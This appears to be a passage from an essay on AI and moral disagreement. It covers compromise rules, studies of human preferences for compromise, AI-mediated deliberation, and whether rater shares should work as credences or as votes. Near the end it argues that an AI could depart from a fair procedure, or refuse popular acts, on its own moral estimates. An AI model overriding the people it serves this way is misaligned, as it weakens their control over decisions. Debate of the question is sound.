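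This is good evidence that Americans don't think the best compromise is the one with the largest total. It is weaker evidence about moral disagreement, because the groups wanted the same kind of benefit and didn't disagree about right and wrong. Asking for a "compromise" may also have pushed people towards equal shares. The Nash product also needs a natural zero from which to measure benefits. A health department can measure from its current prices, but the honesty view has no obvious zero for a lie. The choice of rule may not often matter, though. When Moore and colleagues applied both rules to existing data, they gave different answers in 15% of cases in a collection of everyday moral dilemmas and 0.7% in a survey about self-driving cars.

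Later work includes dilemmas that are more clearly moral. *Can LLMs Imagine Moral Alternatives Beyond Binary Dilemmas?* (Choi, Yang and colleagues, 2026) added a compromise and an option that reframed the problem to 307 two-option dilemmas, some based on film plots and others on risky situations an AI might face. Five people judged each dilemma. They chose the compromise 35% of the time when a person had written the new options and 38% when GPT-5 had, compared with the 25% expected from picking among the four options at random. They rarely chose it in the film-based dilemmas about safety, perhaps because a half-measure that leaves someone in danger seems worse than either clear choice.

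None of these experiments tested whether people would accept an AI that imposed the compromise. *A Contractualist Argumentation Framework for Moral Decision-Making* (2026) cites research suggesting that people trust humans and social robots that reason about what everyone could agree to more than those that apply utilitarian or deontological rules. *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment* (2025) argues for building AI around that kind of reasoning.

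An AI can also help people reach an agreement themselves. In *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (2024), a model drafted statements of a group's shared position on social and political issues, then revised them after members criticized them. The study's 5,734 participants tended to prefer the model's statements to those of human mediators, choosing them 56% of the time according to Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health's *Using AI can help groups find common ground on polarizing topics*. The model's statements presented the majority's position better than the mediators' did, with no significant difference in how well they included the minority's. Members often moved towards a shared view afterwards. That is a good result for an AI that seeks a compromise, but an AI that hedges between moral views should not count the new agreement as many independent verdicts.

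### Shares as fair voting weights

Defenders of the proposal could respond to the objections about evidence by giving up the claim that shares are credences. The comfort view would then get 60% of the say because 60% of raters hold it, without any assumption that it has a 60% chance of being true.

Seeking a fair compromise between people doesn't depend on whether the raters are better than chance at ethics, or whether there is a moral truth for them to find. If 60 raters learned their view from the same community, they still count as 60 people.

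But the defense removes most of the argument for MEC, which was about how to act when in doubt. An AI that uses shares only as votes isn't in doubt. The weighted sum becomes a utilitarian total of how much the raters say is at stake for each side. A defender could argue that people who care more should have more say, but that view of fairness is controversial, and most of Moore and colleagues' participants rejected the analogous rule for sharing benefits. If fairness means an equal say on each question, the lie wins 60 to 40, and the AI loses its reason to tell the daughter the truth. It also loses its reason to look for a better answer, because a new argument can affect the vote only by changing people's minds.

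If moral verdicts are treated as votes, it also matters who cast them. Dutch car commuters and Reddit users did not know they were voting on how an AI should behave, and most of the people such an AI would affect were never asked. In *Moral Disagreement and the Limits of AI Value Alignment* (2025), Schuster and Kilov argue that crowdsourcing, RLHF and written constitutions for AI all fail to give controversial outputs either enough epistemic justification or political legitimacy. If they are right, treating a poor source of evidence as a vote does not make it an adequate basis for an AI's behavior.

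It would be better for the AI to keep its credences separate from its voting weights. The credences would reflect all its evidence, including the raters' reasons and how much their influences overlap. The voting weights would go to the people a decision affects. In most disputes, including the one about seat belts, the AI could then follow a fair procedure even if it privately leaned to one side. Following Barrett and Schmidt, it would depart from the result only to avoid a serious chance of a grave wrong.

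Even then, an AI that overrides people based on its own moral estimates is more worrying than a government that voters can remove. One safeguard is to let the AI refuse to carry out a popular act that it thinks may be gravely wrong and explain why, but leave the decision to people. This would work for the lie, which the assistant can decline to tell, but not for the firefighting robot, because both rooms will burn if it refuses to choose one.
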